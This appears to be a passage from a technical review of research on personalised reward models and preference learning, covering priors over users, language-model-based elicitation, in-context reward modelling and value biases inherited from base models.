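The main sources of real preferences are PRISM, in which crowdworkers scored answers from several language models, and Reddit TL;DR, in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Chatbot Arena also contains people's choices between chatbot answers. The users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are simulated. Each PersonalLLM user's reward is a weighted sum of scores from ten existing reward models, and each HelpSteer2 user's reward is a weighted sum of five human ratings.

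The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly. "Seen" users took part in training. The shared model is a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, except for the phone screens, where it is an equal average of the earlier users.

| Study | Data | Comparisons per new user | Seen users | New users | Shared model, new users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
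| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | half of each user's data | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 0.7 |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | about 10 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 60.4 | 2.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most varied users | 9 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 4.6 |
| Xu, Wei and colleagues | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 | 5.8 |
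| Xu, Wei and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 12 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 78.1 | 2.9 |
| Xu, Wei and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | 10 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 8.0 |
| Xu, Wei and colleagues | PersonalLLM, least varied users | 9 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 6.5 |
| Peng and colleagues | Phone screens | 8 | – | 62.1 | 61.1 | 0.9 |

Two of the largest gains are large in large part because the shared model was weak. In the tests by Xu, Wei and colleagues, the shared model did worse on Reddit TL;DR and HelpSteer2 than the pretrained reward model whose activations it used. *PerSPL* beat Meta Reward Modeling by only 0.3 points for new users on each of these data sets. The unlabelled responses themselves added between 0 and 0.6 points for new users.

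Most of the improvement comes from what people have in common. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues started from a pretrained reward model that predicted 59.5% of new users' choices. Training it on other people's comparisons raised this to 64.2%, and adding the new user's own comparisons raised it to 64.9%. The pattern was similar for the phone screens, where a pretrained model for judging screens scored 56.5%, an equal average of the earlier users scored 61.1%, and adding eight answers from the new user raised this to 62.1%.

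Peng and colleagues also generated screens for 12 new people, who preferred the ones chosen by the user-bank method in 60% of comparisons. Screens chosen using the person's written description of their tastes won 51%. None of the alternatives used the earlier users' judgments without the eight answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from personalisation.

Personalising a model can also make it less accurate. When Lee and colleagues tested five personalised methods on the most varied PersonalLLM users, four were less accurate than the shared model for new users. *LoRe* scored 88.6% against the shared model's 90.5%, even though these users' rewards are weighted sums, as it assumes. Another of the four predicted 94.4% of choices for seen users but only 81.1% for new ones. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that removing the learned starting weights lowered their method's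 accuracy to 63.1%, below the shared model's. With only ten comparisons, even a short list of weights can be so uncertain that the average across users is a better guess.

### The people behind the data

Cai and colleagues used 1,287 PRISM participants, after removing everyone with fewer than six conversations. Lee and colleagues used a demographically balanced subset of 1,246 crowdworkers. Reddit TL;DR has a much less varied set of annotators. Both studies kept only the 40 who had labelled at least 50 pairs, identified only by ID number. They used 20 of these annotators for training, so in these experiments the prior over what anyone wants from a summary comes from those 20 people.

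The cut-offs leave out people who gave little feedback, and the prior matters most for them. An annotator judging summaries of strangers' posts may also value different things in a summary than someone who needs it.

The phone-screen bank is just as narrow. Its 20 members ranged from students who had taken at least one course in interface design to professional designers. The 12 people in the later test came from a university mailing list, were between 25 and 32 years old, and also had some design experience. In the other studies, the new users came from the same pool as the seen ones, so the similar accuracy for the two groups shows that the methods work for more people of the same kind but is little evidence about people outside that pool.

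### A value that no earlier user had

The span of φ is the set of reward functions that a model can express as w · φ. If a new user's reward function lies outside the span, the learner settles on the closest one inside it, however many comparisons the user gives. The owner whose robot could not take the cat into account had the same problem.

Suppose a new user wants detailed answers and cares twice as much about candour, meaning that an answer admits what it doesn't know. Warmth doesn't matter to them. Their reward is

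detail + 2 × candour

No earlier user's choices depended on candour, so φ scores only detail and warmth. Suppose also that the differences between answers in each quality follow bell curves of equal width, and that more candid answers tend to be colder, with a correlation of −0.5 between differences in candour and warmth. Differences in detail are unrelated to differences in either.

With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting weights are about 0.7 for detail and −0.7 for warmth. These weights represent the user's wish for candour as a dislike of warmth. The resulting ranking agrees with the user's true reward function on 72% of pairs. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, as in *LoRe*, the closest choice puts all the weight on detail and agrees on 65%.

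The errors are easier to see in single pairs. If two answers are equally detailed and warm but one is a point more candid, the user picks the candid one 88% of the time. The model predicts 50% whatever its weights, because φ(A) and φ(B) are the same. If the candid answer is also a point warmer, the user still picks it 88% of the time, but the model with the fitted weights of 0.7 and −0.7 predicts about 33%.

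Meta Reward Modeling, Variational Reward Factorization and *PerSPL* all keep φ fixed for new users, so they have the same limit. The user bank has a stricter limit because its predictions are averages with non-negative weights. If all the earlier users preferred the same design in every similar pair, the program will predict that the new user does too, regardless of their answers. Neural processes have no fixed span in this sense, but their networks have only learned to produce reward functions like those of earlier users.

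The simulated benchmarks can't be used to measure how often this happens, because every new PersonalLLM user is a mixture of the same ten reward models as the earlier users. *PerSPL* predicted 95.5% of these users' choices with two shared scores, so the ten models probably differ in only a few ways that matter, and real users might differ in more.

### Whether a shared model is any better

Atypical users may do even worse without personalised models. A single shared reward model gives everyone the same weights, which are one point in the span. If those weights are equal in the example above, the shared model agrees with the candour-loving user on 50% of pairs, compared with 65% or 72% for the personalised model. With enough comparisons, weights fitted to one person should describe that person at least as well as weights fitted to everyone, but with only a few they may describe that person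 worse.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately for users with common and uncommon preferences. In the PersonalLLM data set, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the other users. In a second data set, DSP, each user had one of five types of preference, and the minority was the three types that each made up 5% of users.

| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
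|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The reply is right about how poorly the shared model serves minorities. On DSP, it predicts their choices much less accurately than a coin toss would, because it has learned the majority's preferences and these users often prefer the opposite. P-RLHF, a personalised method, more than doubles that accuracy with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority.

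VPL and GPO are personalised too, but they do worse than the shared model for the PersonalLLM minority and about the same for the DSP minority. Both infer a user's preferences from a sample of their choices, whereas P-RLHF learns a separate list of numbers for each user's ID during training. The reply is therefore well supported for people whose own comparisons were in the training data, but unproven for a newcomer who has given only a few answers. None of these models uses the w · φ form.

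Cai and colleagues report that their model was 37.9% accurate for the tenth of new PRISM users whose preferences it predicted worst. This doesn't show that the model does worse on atypical users, because each person had only about nine test comparisons. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the bottom tenth at about 37%.

### Widening the prior

One remedy is to give φ more scores, but in two studies this helped only up to a point. Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20, and accuracy peaked at 8 or 12, depending on the data. Cai and colleagues saw no further gain after two. These results are averages over all users, so they would hardly change if an extra score helped only a few people. Extra scores are also learned from the same people's preferences. Making the scores differ from one another seems to matter more. When Lee and colleagues removed a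 penalty that keeps the scores distinct, accuracy on PersonalLLM fell by 3.6 points.

Training can also give more weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly. When Cai and colleagues did this, overall accuracy for new PRISM users rose by 0.4 points, and accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth rose by 0.7.

*PAFO* trains a specialist reward model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce all their judgments. A specialist for the DSP minority reached 82.7% accuracy on that group but only 49.4% on the majority. The combined model kept part of the minority's gain and nearly all of the majority's accuracy. It can be used without group labels, but the designer has to sort users into groups for training, so the method can only help groups that the designer has data on.

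Hedged predictions are a partial safeguard. On PRISM, Variational Reward Factorization reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. But it measures uncertainty by the disagreement among the shared scores. If it represented the candour-loving user by the detail score alone, that disagreement would be zero, and its predictions would be as confident as for someone who wanted only detail.

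Someone in the training data must have made choices that depend on candour for φ to include it. The designer can recruit such people, or start from a model that has already learned about candour from another source.

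## Language models as the source of the prior

A language model can learn about candour from its training text, which includes complaints about overconfident experts and praise for people who admit what they don't know. The text also includes a great deal about broken vases and frightened cats. A designer can therefore use the model to add concerns to the prior that no earlier user had and that the designer never thought of.

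Researchers have used language models to list features that might matter to someone, interview the person, write hypotheses about the person's goals, and score new options based on a few of the person's choices. These uses differ in how much of the prior people can read.

### Naming the features

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use the language model for the parts of the problem that involve words and leave the inference to Bayes' rule. Their system, OPEN, predicts which news articles a person would rather read. It starts by giving GPT-4 a description of the task. GPT-4 returns ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, ranked by importance. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the ranking sets the prior over the weights:

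θᵢ ~ wᵢ × N(0, σ²),  wᵢ = 1.2 − 0.12i

GPT-4's ranking of the features determines how much a user's answer changes the system's estimates. With the features numbered from 0 to 9, the multiplier wᵢ falls from 1.2 for the top feature to 0.12 for the bottom one. Suppose σ is 1 and the user's first answer depends on a single feature. The answer moves that feature's average weight from 0 to about 0.56 if it is the top feature, but only to about 0.007 if it is the bottom one.

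The program next chooses from 990 possible comparisons between two imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features. It picks the comparison with the largest expected reduction in the entropy of the weights, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two sample articles. The user's answer updates the weights through the Bradley–Terry model. Exact updating is impractical, so OPEN keeps a sample of possible weight lists, gives more influence to those under which the user's answer was more likely, fits a Gaussian to the result and draws a new sample from it. To predict a choice between two real articles, the program has GPT-4 rate each article on the ten features and then compares the weighted sums.

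OPEN starts every weight with a mean of zero, so before the first answer it gives each article in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. GPT-4 has supplied the features people differ on, but not which way they lean. That is reasonable for news, but for the household robot it would bring back the absurd assumption that owners are as likely to enjoy breakages as to mind them. GPT-4 could easily have supplied the sign of the weight on breakages.

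After every answer, anyone can read the ten features, their order, and each weight with its uncertainty, but they can't see why GPT-4 chose those ten. OPEN also keeps the list fixed during the conversation, so it can miss a concern, just as the robot missed the cat.

Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of questioning and prediction methods on 39 to 48 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between New York Times articles in 15 pairs. Each combination was scored by its rise in accuracy since the start, added up over the conversation so that early gains counted for more. OPEN scored higher than a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. It also scored higher than one in which GPT-4 predicted the choices from the same questions and answers, so the explicit calculation made better use of the answers than the language model did. Users specified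 their preferences much less accurately when they saw the raw lists of features instead of a question in plain English.

Participants also ranked the features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. People may know that they care about both science and politics without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

### Asking the questions

OPEN grew out of an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 both wrote the questions and predicted the person's answers. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 is prompted with a description of the task and the conversation so far, and writes a question meant to be informative. In one version it invents borderline cases for the person to judge, in another it asks yes/no questions, and in a third it asks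 open-ended ones. After five minutes, GPT-4 receives a second prompt with the transcript and a new case, and estimates the probability that this person would answer "yes".

The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and GPT-4 received this paragraph in place of a transcript.

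GATE did better than these paragraphs in seven of ten settings on a measure that rewarded speed, and in six of ten on the final predictions. Yes/no questions did better for all three subjects, though for the loaf of bread the study was too small to show that the difference was real. Users found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring. Li and colleagues noticed that some people's written instructions were wrong about their own preferences. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A question about universities would have caught this, just as a question about a vase would have helped the robot. With GATE, the language model generates the questions, so no designer has to think of them.

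The prior is in GPT-4's weights, and it affects both which questions GPT-4 asks and how it interprets the answers. A reader can inspect the transcript and the predicted probabilities but has no list of candidate preferences to check. GPT-4's predictions before the first question would reveal part of the prior, but the published scores measure only how much five minutes of conversation improved those predictions, not how accurate they were to begin with. There was still much to learn, because the average test question divided participants about as much as a 78 to 22 split would.

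In the later study by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4 asked one group of participants open-ended questions without an explicit record of what it was unsure about. One user in this group wrote that it ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept asking the same question. Handa and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 relying too heavily on its prior.

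Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a full description of someone's taste in films and remove one item at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each removal, a large model writes a question whose answer would restore the missing item. They then fine-tune a smaller model to produce that question from the incomplete description. The smaller model learns to restore the items in the opposite order, so it asks about genres before directors.

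The users in that work were simulated. A language model wrote a description of each user from a real person's film ratings, and a second model answered questions from that description. If the description didn't cover a question, the simulated user replied "I don't know", which the researchers took to mean that the user had no preference. A questioner trained this way learns to recover what a language model would write about someone, and it isn't rewarded for asking about anything the description left out.

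### Writing hypotheses in words

A learner that can consider only weighted sums of features will miss many ordinary motives, such as wanting a quick lunch today because of a meeting. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) let a language model write hypotheses about a person's motives in plain English. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action. These estimates are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and an ordinary program does the multiplication.

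In the main test, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant until the Japanese one comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, the walk suggests weak or inconsistent preferences. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, and each started with a probability of 5%.

When the restaurant was closed, the method assigned a probability of 48.4% to the hypothesis "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican", so the walk had in effect raised the odds of that hypothesis about eighteenfold. When the restaurant was open, the same hypothesis got 0.3%. For the closed restaurant, GPT-4o gave the hypothesis only 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly, and 11.9% when told to go through all the steps in a single reply. As with OPEN, the language model's knowledge was more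 useful when a separate program combined the evidence.

In a second scenario, Carol watches what her colleague Alice eats on four occasions so that she can book a restaurant for her birthday. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but circumstances such as illness or a limited choice stop her from eating it on three of the four occasions. The method gave 37.1% probability to the two hypotheses that matched her tastes. The direct approach gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on three hypotheses about plain or comfort food, because it treated what Alice could get as what she wanted. A language model played Alice, so the result shows that the method can allow for circumstances, but not how well it would infer a real colleague's tastes.

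The prior is uniform over the hypotheses, but the language model largely determines it by choosing which ideas go on the list and how often each appears. Three of the 20 hypotheses about Alice concerned plain or comfort food, so a uniform prior would give that idea a 15% probability before she had eaten anything. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the method could then entrench.

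The language model also supplies the likelihoods, so it provides the human choice model as well as the prior. If the robot's list includes "the owner minds breakages but misjudges gaps", and the language model assigns a high probability to a broken vase under that hypothesis, three accidents no longer make "be quick" the obvious explanation. The theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes still applies, so the method still needs normative assumptions. These now come from what people have written about one another, and a reader can check them in the table of hypotheses and likelihoods that the method produces.

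Hypotheses in words can also summarise a person's ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a language model some of a person's past ratings and ask it to describe the values behind them. A second model receives only this description, called a value profile, and predicts the person's other ratings. For example, when asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the second model assigned a 92% probability to "moral" if the profile stressed individual liberty and a 94% probability to "immoral" if it stressed the collective good.

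Sorensen and colleagues measured the value of a profile by comparing a model's prediction errors with the profile and without any information about the person. They did the same for the raw ratings. On four large data sets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. The predicting model had been fine-tuned on the ratings of half the people in each data set, so its prior combines what it learned from pretraining with those people's preferences. One of the data sets used 4,500 separate values, rights and duties as raters in place of people.

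People can read and edit their own profiles, unlike the weights of a network. Sorensen and colleagues also checked that a profile's wording affects the predictions as a reader would expect. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the data set. The test used pairs chosen for their very different predictions, so it doesn't show whether small edits work as intended.

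*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that starts from named values such as care, fairness and loyalty. A language model scores each possible response on every value, guided by a few scored examples, and a program picks the response whose scores are closest to a target profile. Someone has to supply the person's profile. The prior is in the list of values and in how the language model interprets each one.

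### Learning from comparisons in the context

A model can also use a few comparisons to produce a score without putting anything into words. An ordinary reward model cannot do this because its standards are fixed once training ends. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that takes labelled comparisons as part of its input, a method they call variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM).

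The network's input is N examples, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, followed by a new prompt and one answer to it. It outputs a utility u and a confidence score s for that answer. For a new pair, let w be the answer that people preferred and l the other. The four outputs then give

μ = σ(u_w − u_l)
τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1

where σ is the logistic curve and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The chance z that the preferred answer wins has the posterior Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ). Its mean is μ, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The concentration τ works like a total number of pseudo-counts. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 10, for example, the posterior is Beta(8, 2), which was one of the robot's priors for careful tidying.

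Training minimises

−E[log z] + λ(N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀))

The first term rewards the network for predicting the winner. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises it for moving away from the prior Beta(α₀, β₀). The penalty's strength is λ(N) = λ/N, so it weakens as the number of examples, N, grows.

Collecting the terms shows what the best output is. Apart from a constant, the loss equals λ(N) times the divergence between the network's distribution and Beta(α₀ + 1/λ(N), β₀). The loss is therefore lowest when the two match, which gives

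μ* = (α₀ + 1/λ(N)) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ(N))
τ* = α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ(N)

Hong, Tang and Wang use the uniform prior, with α₀ = β₀ = 1. The last column of the table gives the lead in utility that produces each μ*.

| Setting | λ(N) | Best mean μ* | Best concentration τ* | Lead in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, one example | 1 | 2/3 (0.667) | 3 | 0.69 |
| λ = 1, 16 examples | 1/16 | 17/18 (0.944) | 18 | 2.83 |
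| λ = 0.1, one example | 1/10 | 11/12 (0.917) | 12 | 2.40 |
| λ = 0.1, 16 examples | 1/160 | 161/162 (0.994) | 162 | 5.08 |

At λ(N) = 1, the best posterior is Beta(2, 1), the result of applying Bayes' rule to a uniform prior and one comparison. At λ(N) = 1/16, it is Beta(17, 1), as if the user had compared these two answers 16 times and always chosen the same one. Nobody has made those 16 comparisons, because the examples come from other prompts. Under this formula, the designer's choice of λ sets how confident the network should become. The main experiments use λ = 0.1, which makes each example count as ten comparisons.

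For a pair with a known winner, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's lead in reward grows, so training can widen the lead without limit. ICRM's penalty prevents this by making the optimum finite, so widening the lead past the value in the table increases the loss.

The formula for τ* depends on the number of examples but not on their content. At the optimum, a high concentration τ therefore means that the context held many examples, even if they had little to do with the new pair, so τ does not measure how well the model understands the user.

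The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), favours neither answer, so it does not account for how a handful of comparisons about some prompts can guide the score for another. The knowledge that makes this possible is in the network's weights. Hong, Tang and Wang started from base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, because later training might have biased the models' preferences. Base models also have leanings, which can pass into a reward model built on them. They then trained the models on about 65,000 comparisons from a public preference dataset. What the network learned from pretraining and from these comparisons is also part of the prior, although Beta(1, 1) does not include it.

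Hong, Tang and Wang measured how the examples affected performance on RM-Bench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers. The examples came from the same domain as the test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the model built on Qwen3-4B and for an ordinary reward model that received no examples.

| Examples | Chat | Safety | Code | Maths | Average |
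|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 92.4 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, none | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

In the safety column, the model judged correctly 86% of the time after seeing one example. A single example can hardly teach that, so much of the ability must already have been in the weights. In chat, one example left the model at chance, and results varied widely with the example chosen. ICRM needed 64 examples to match the ordinary reward model, so by the benchmark's own standards it saves no feedback.

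ICRM's advantage is that it can adopt other standards. When Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the labels in the examples, so that harmful or dishonest answers appeared as the preferred ones, the model followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of new pairs. The ordinary reward model cannot use examples this way, and adding 64 of them to its input lowered its accuracy on RM-Bench from 70.2% to 67.8%. Because ICRM is so flexible, its prior barely protects values that a designer would want every user's model to keep. Hong, Tang and Wang recommend separate safeguards for those values.

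They also reversed only some of the labels. If 30% of the examples favour the reversed standard, a well-calibrated model should follow that standard in 30% of new pairs. On moral dilemmas, the average gap between the percentage in the examples and the percentage in the model's choices was 9.9 points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. In a separate test on safety comparisons with 32 examples, the gap was 25 points without the penalty and 10 with it. So the uniform prior does help by keeping the model from treating a mixed set of examples as unanimous.

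In all these tests, the examples followed a standard that came from a data set or the experimenters. The tests show that a model can pick up a standard from its context, but a real user's first eight comparisons would probably reflect several concerns at once and include some mistakes.

### Why a human sense of similarity helps

If a person says that stealing sweets is wrong, a learner should expect them to disapprove of shoplifting too, but it can only do so if it treats the two acts as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether language models make better starting points for learning values when their similarity judgments are closer to people's.

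Their learner predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. Suppose it has two scores, y₀ and y₁, measured from a neutral point of zero. Let c_g be the similarity of the new action to each of the two judged actions, c_p the similarity of the judged actions to each other, and σ² each action's similarity to itself. The prediction is

c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p)

Suppose someone scores two thefts at −30 each, with σ² = 1 and c_p = 0.5. If shoplifting has a similarity of 0.7 to both, its predicted score is −28. If the language model estimates the similarity at only 0.1, the prediction is −4, and the learner may try shoplifting to learn its score. Wynn and colleagues show that errors in c_g do more damage than equally large errors in c_p.

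Researchers collected people's moral scores for 50 short descriptions of actions, along with judgments of how similar the actions were. They then took similarity ratings from 20 language and text-embedding models, including GPT-4o, and gave each set to a learner. Each learner chose among 25 of the actions, receiving a noisy human score after each choice, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners earned higher scores in both stages and chose fewer immoral actions when their similarity ratings agreed better with people's. This pattern held for most of the ten values the researchers tested, including honesty and fairness.

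In simulations, learners with a badly distorted sense of similarity between actions did worse than a learner that treated every action separately. When the researchers replaced the moral scores with the number of characters in each description, a human sense of similarity was no longer the best choice, so its benefit depends on the reward being something people care about.

The experiment is better evidence for learning from few distinct cases than for learning from few answers. The learner received up to 1,000 scores on 25 actions, or about 40 per action, which no user would supply. The scores were also averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the learner was learning a shared view rather than one person's.

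### Individuals and group averages

Human-like similarity significantly helped with unseen actions for every value except how difficult an action is. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. The same problem could affect any prior drawn from text, because text records what people tend to think but contains little about how a particular person differs.

When a language model has little information about someone, it may rely on what it associates with their group. Suppose that 80% of a group want brief responses, but one member wants detailed ones and gives feedback that is correct 80% of the time. If the model starts from the true 80%, one piece of feedback favoring detail brings the odds from 4 to 1 against that preference to even. If it exaggerates the group's preference to 95%, the odds start at 19 to 1, and it takes a net three pieces of feedback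 to bring them past even. An exaggerated stereotype therefore increases the feedback needed from the people whom the prior already describes worst.

Sorensen and colleagues compared group information with individual information. On most of their data sets, a person's demographic details barely improved the predictions, even when combined. The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than value profiles. Profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions.

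They also sorted people into groups by testing 100 candidate profiles and assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. In the opinion survey, one of the resulting groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. For judgments of toxic language, two profiles kept 60% of the useful information. Those groups were demographically mixed and differed mainly in how much offensive language people would tolerate. A model without demographic labels can therefore still reconstruct a demographic group when membership in it predicts opinions. A conservative with an unusual view on one issue may get the usual conservative prediction until they rate something that reveals the difference.

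Language models seem to be weaker stand-ins for people on moral questions than on matters of taste. In 2023, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 invented biographies and had it answer in place of human participants. This worked well for questions about articles and email addresses, but not for a moral question about stealing a loaf of bread. Sorensen and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2. Models newer than these and GPT-4 may predict individuals considerably better, but better prediction would not settle which values explain a person's ratings. Someone who rates insults as harmless might believe in free speech or might simply be used to hearing them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model writing the profile may pick one such explanation arbitrarily. They suggest letting people correct their profiles, and leave to future work whether people feel well represented by them.

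## Values a reward model inherits from its base model

An ordinary reward model also gets a prior from a language model, even if the developer never asks the language model for features, questions or hypotheses, because training starts from the base model's weights. The comparisons change some of what those weights produce and leave the rest as it was, just as three tidy-ups in empty rooms did not change the robot's starting weight on breakages.

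In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this starting point remains after training. They compared reward models built on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and found that the two groups score certain values differently.

### Scoring every possible answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers. The researcher picks a question that calls for a value judgment, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer, and the researcher sorts the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including emoji,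 bits of computer code and blank spaces. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it is certain to find the ones the model scores highest and lowest.

The researchers also tried listing the most probable answers of fine-tuned language models, but this put too much weight on common words such as "The" and "A".

The same developer trained two of the reward models in the 2025 paper on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

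Christian and colleagues went beyond single words by using two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled for analysing texts. One lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other lists words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They tested ten leading models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question that varied slightly in wording. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

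On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing. This rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a ranking drawn from the higher group beats one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time. The families therefore overlap a good deal. Even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

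The second dictionary gave less consistent results. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a tendency to rank certain words higher whatever the question.

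Reward models normally score answers much longer than one word. The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens and found the same qualitative patterns, which is weak evidence that the one-word results extend to longer answers. But Christian and colleagues did not test whether a Llama-based model prefers a paragraph of advice that puts career before family, or train assistants on the two kinds of reward model to see whether the assistants behave differently.

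### A reward function between two language models

The ten reward models came from several developers with their own data and methods, and three of the four Gemma-based ones were much larger than any of the Llama-based ones. To find out where the difference began, Christian and colleagues tested the language models themselves. They measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B each assigned to 82 nouns from the first dictionary as answers to the same questions. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow requests, and the pretrained versions, which have had no such fine-tuning.

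They then compared the two families with a formula that turns any pair of language models into a reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₁(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y after prompt x, the best possible result of this training is

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

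where β sets how far the reward can move the model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The formula works even if nobody trained one model from the other. It gives the reward function that would turn the first model into the second, which Christian and colleagues call an implicit reward model.

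Suppose that Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 5%, while Llama answers "Love" 10% and "Freedom" 50%. With β = 1, and leaving out the constant, the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is 2.3 for "Freedom" and −1.8 for "Love". But a fragment of code with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama would get 6.9, even though both models would almost never produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" 0.63, "Love" −0.63, and the code almost zero.

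To check this weighted score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". The score identified the ten words and stayed at zero for the dictionary's other categories.

With the real models, "Freedom" had the highest score on the question about the greatest thing ever, out of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Model size therefore can't explain the difference between the families.

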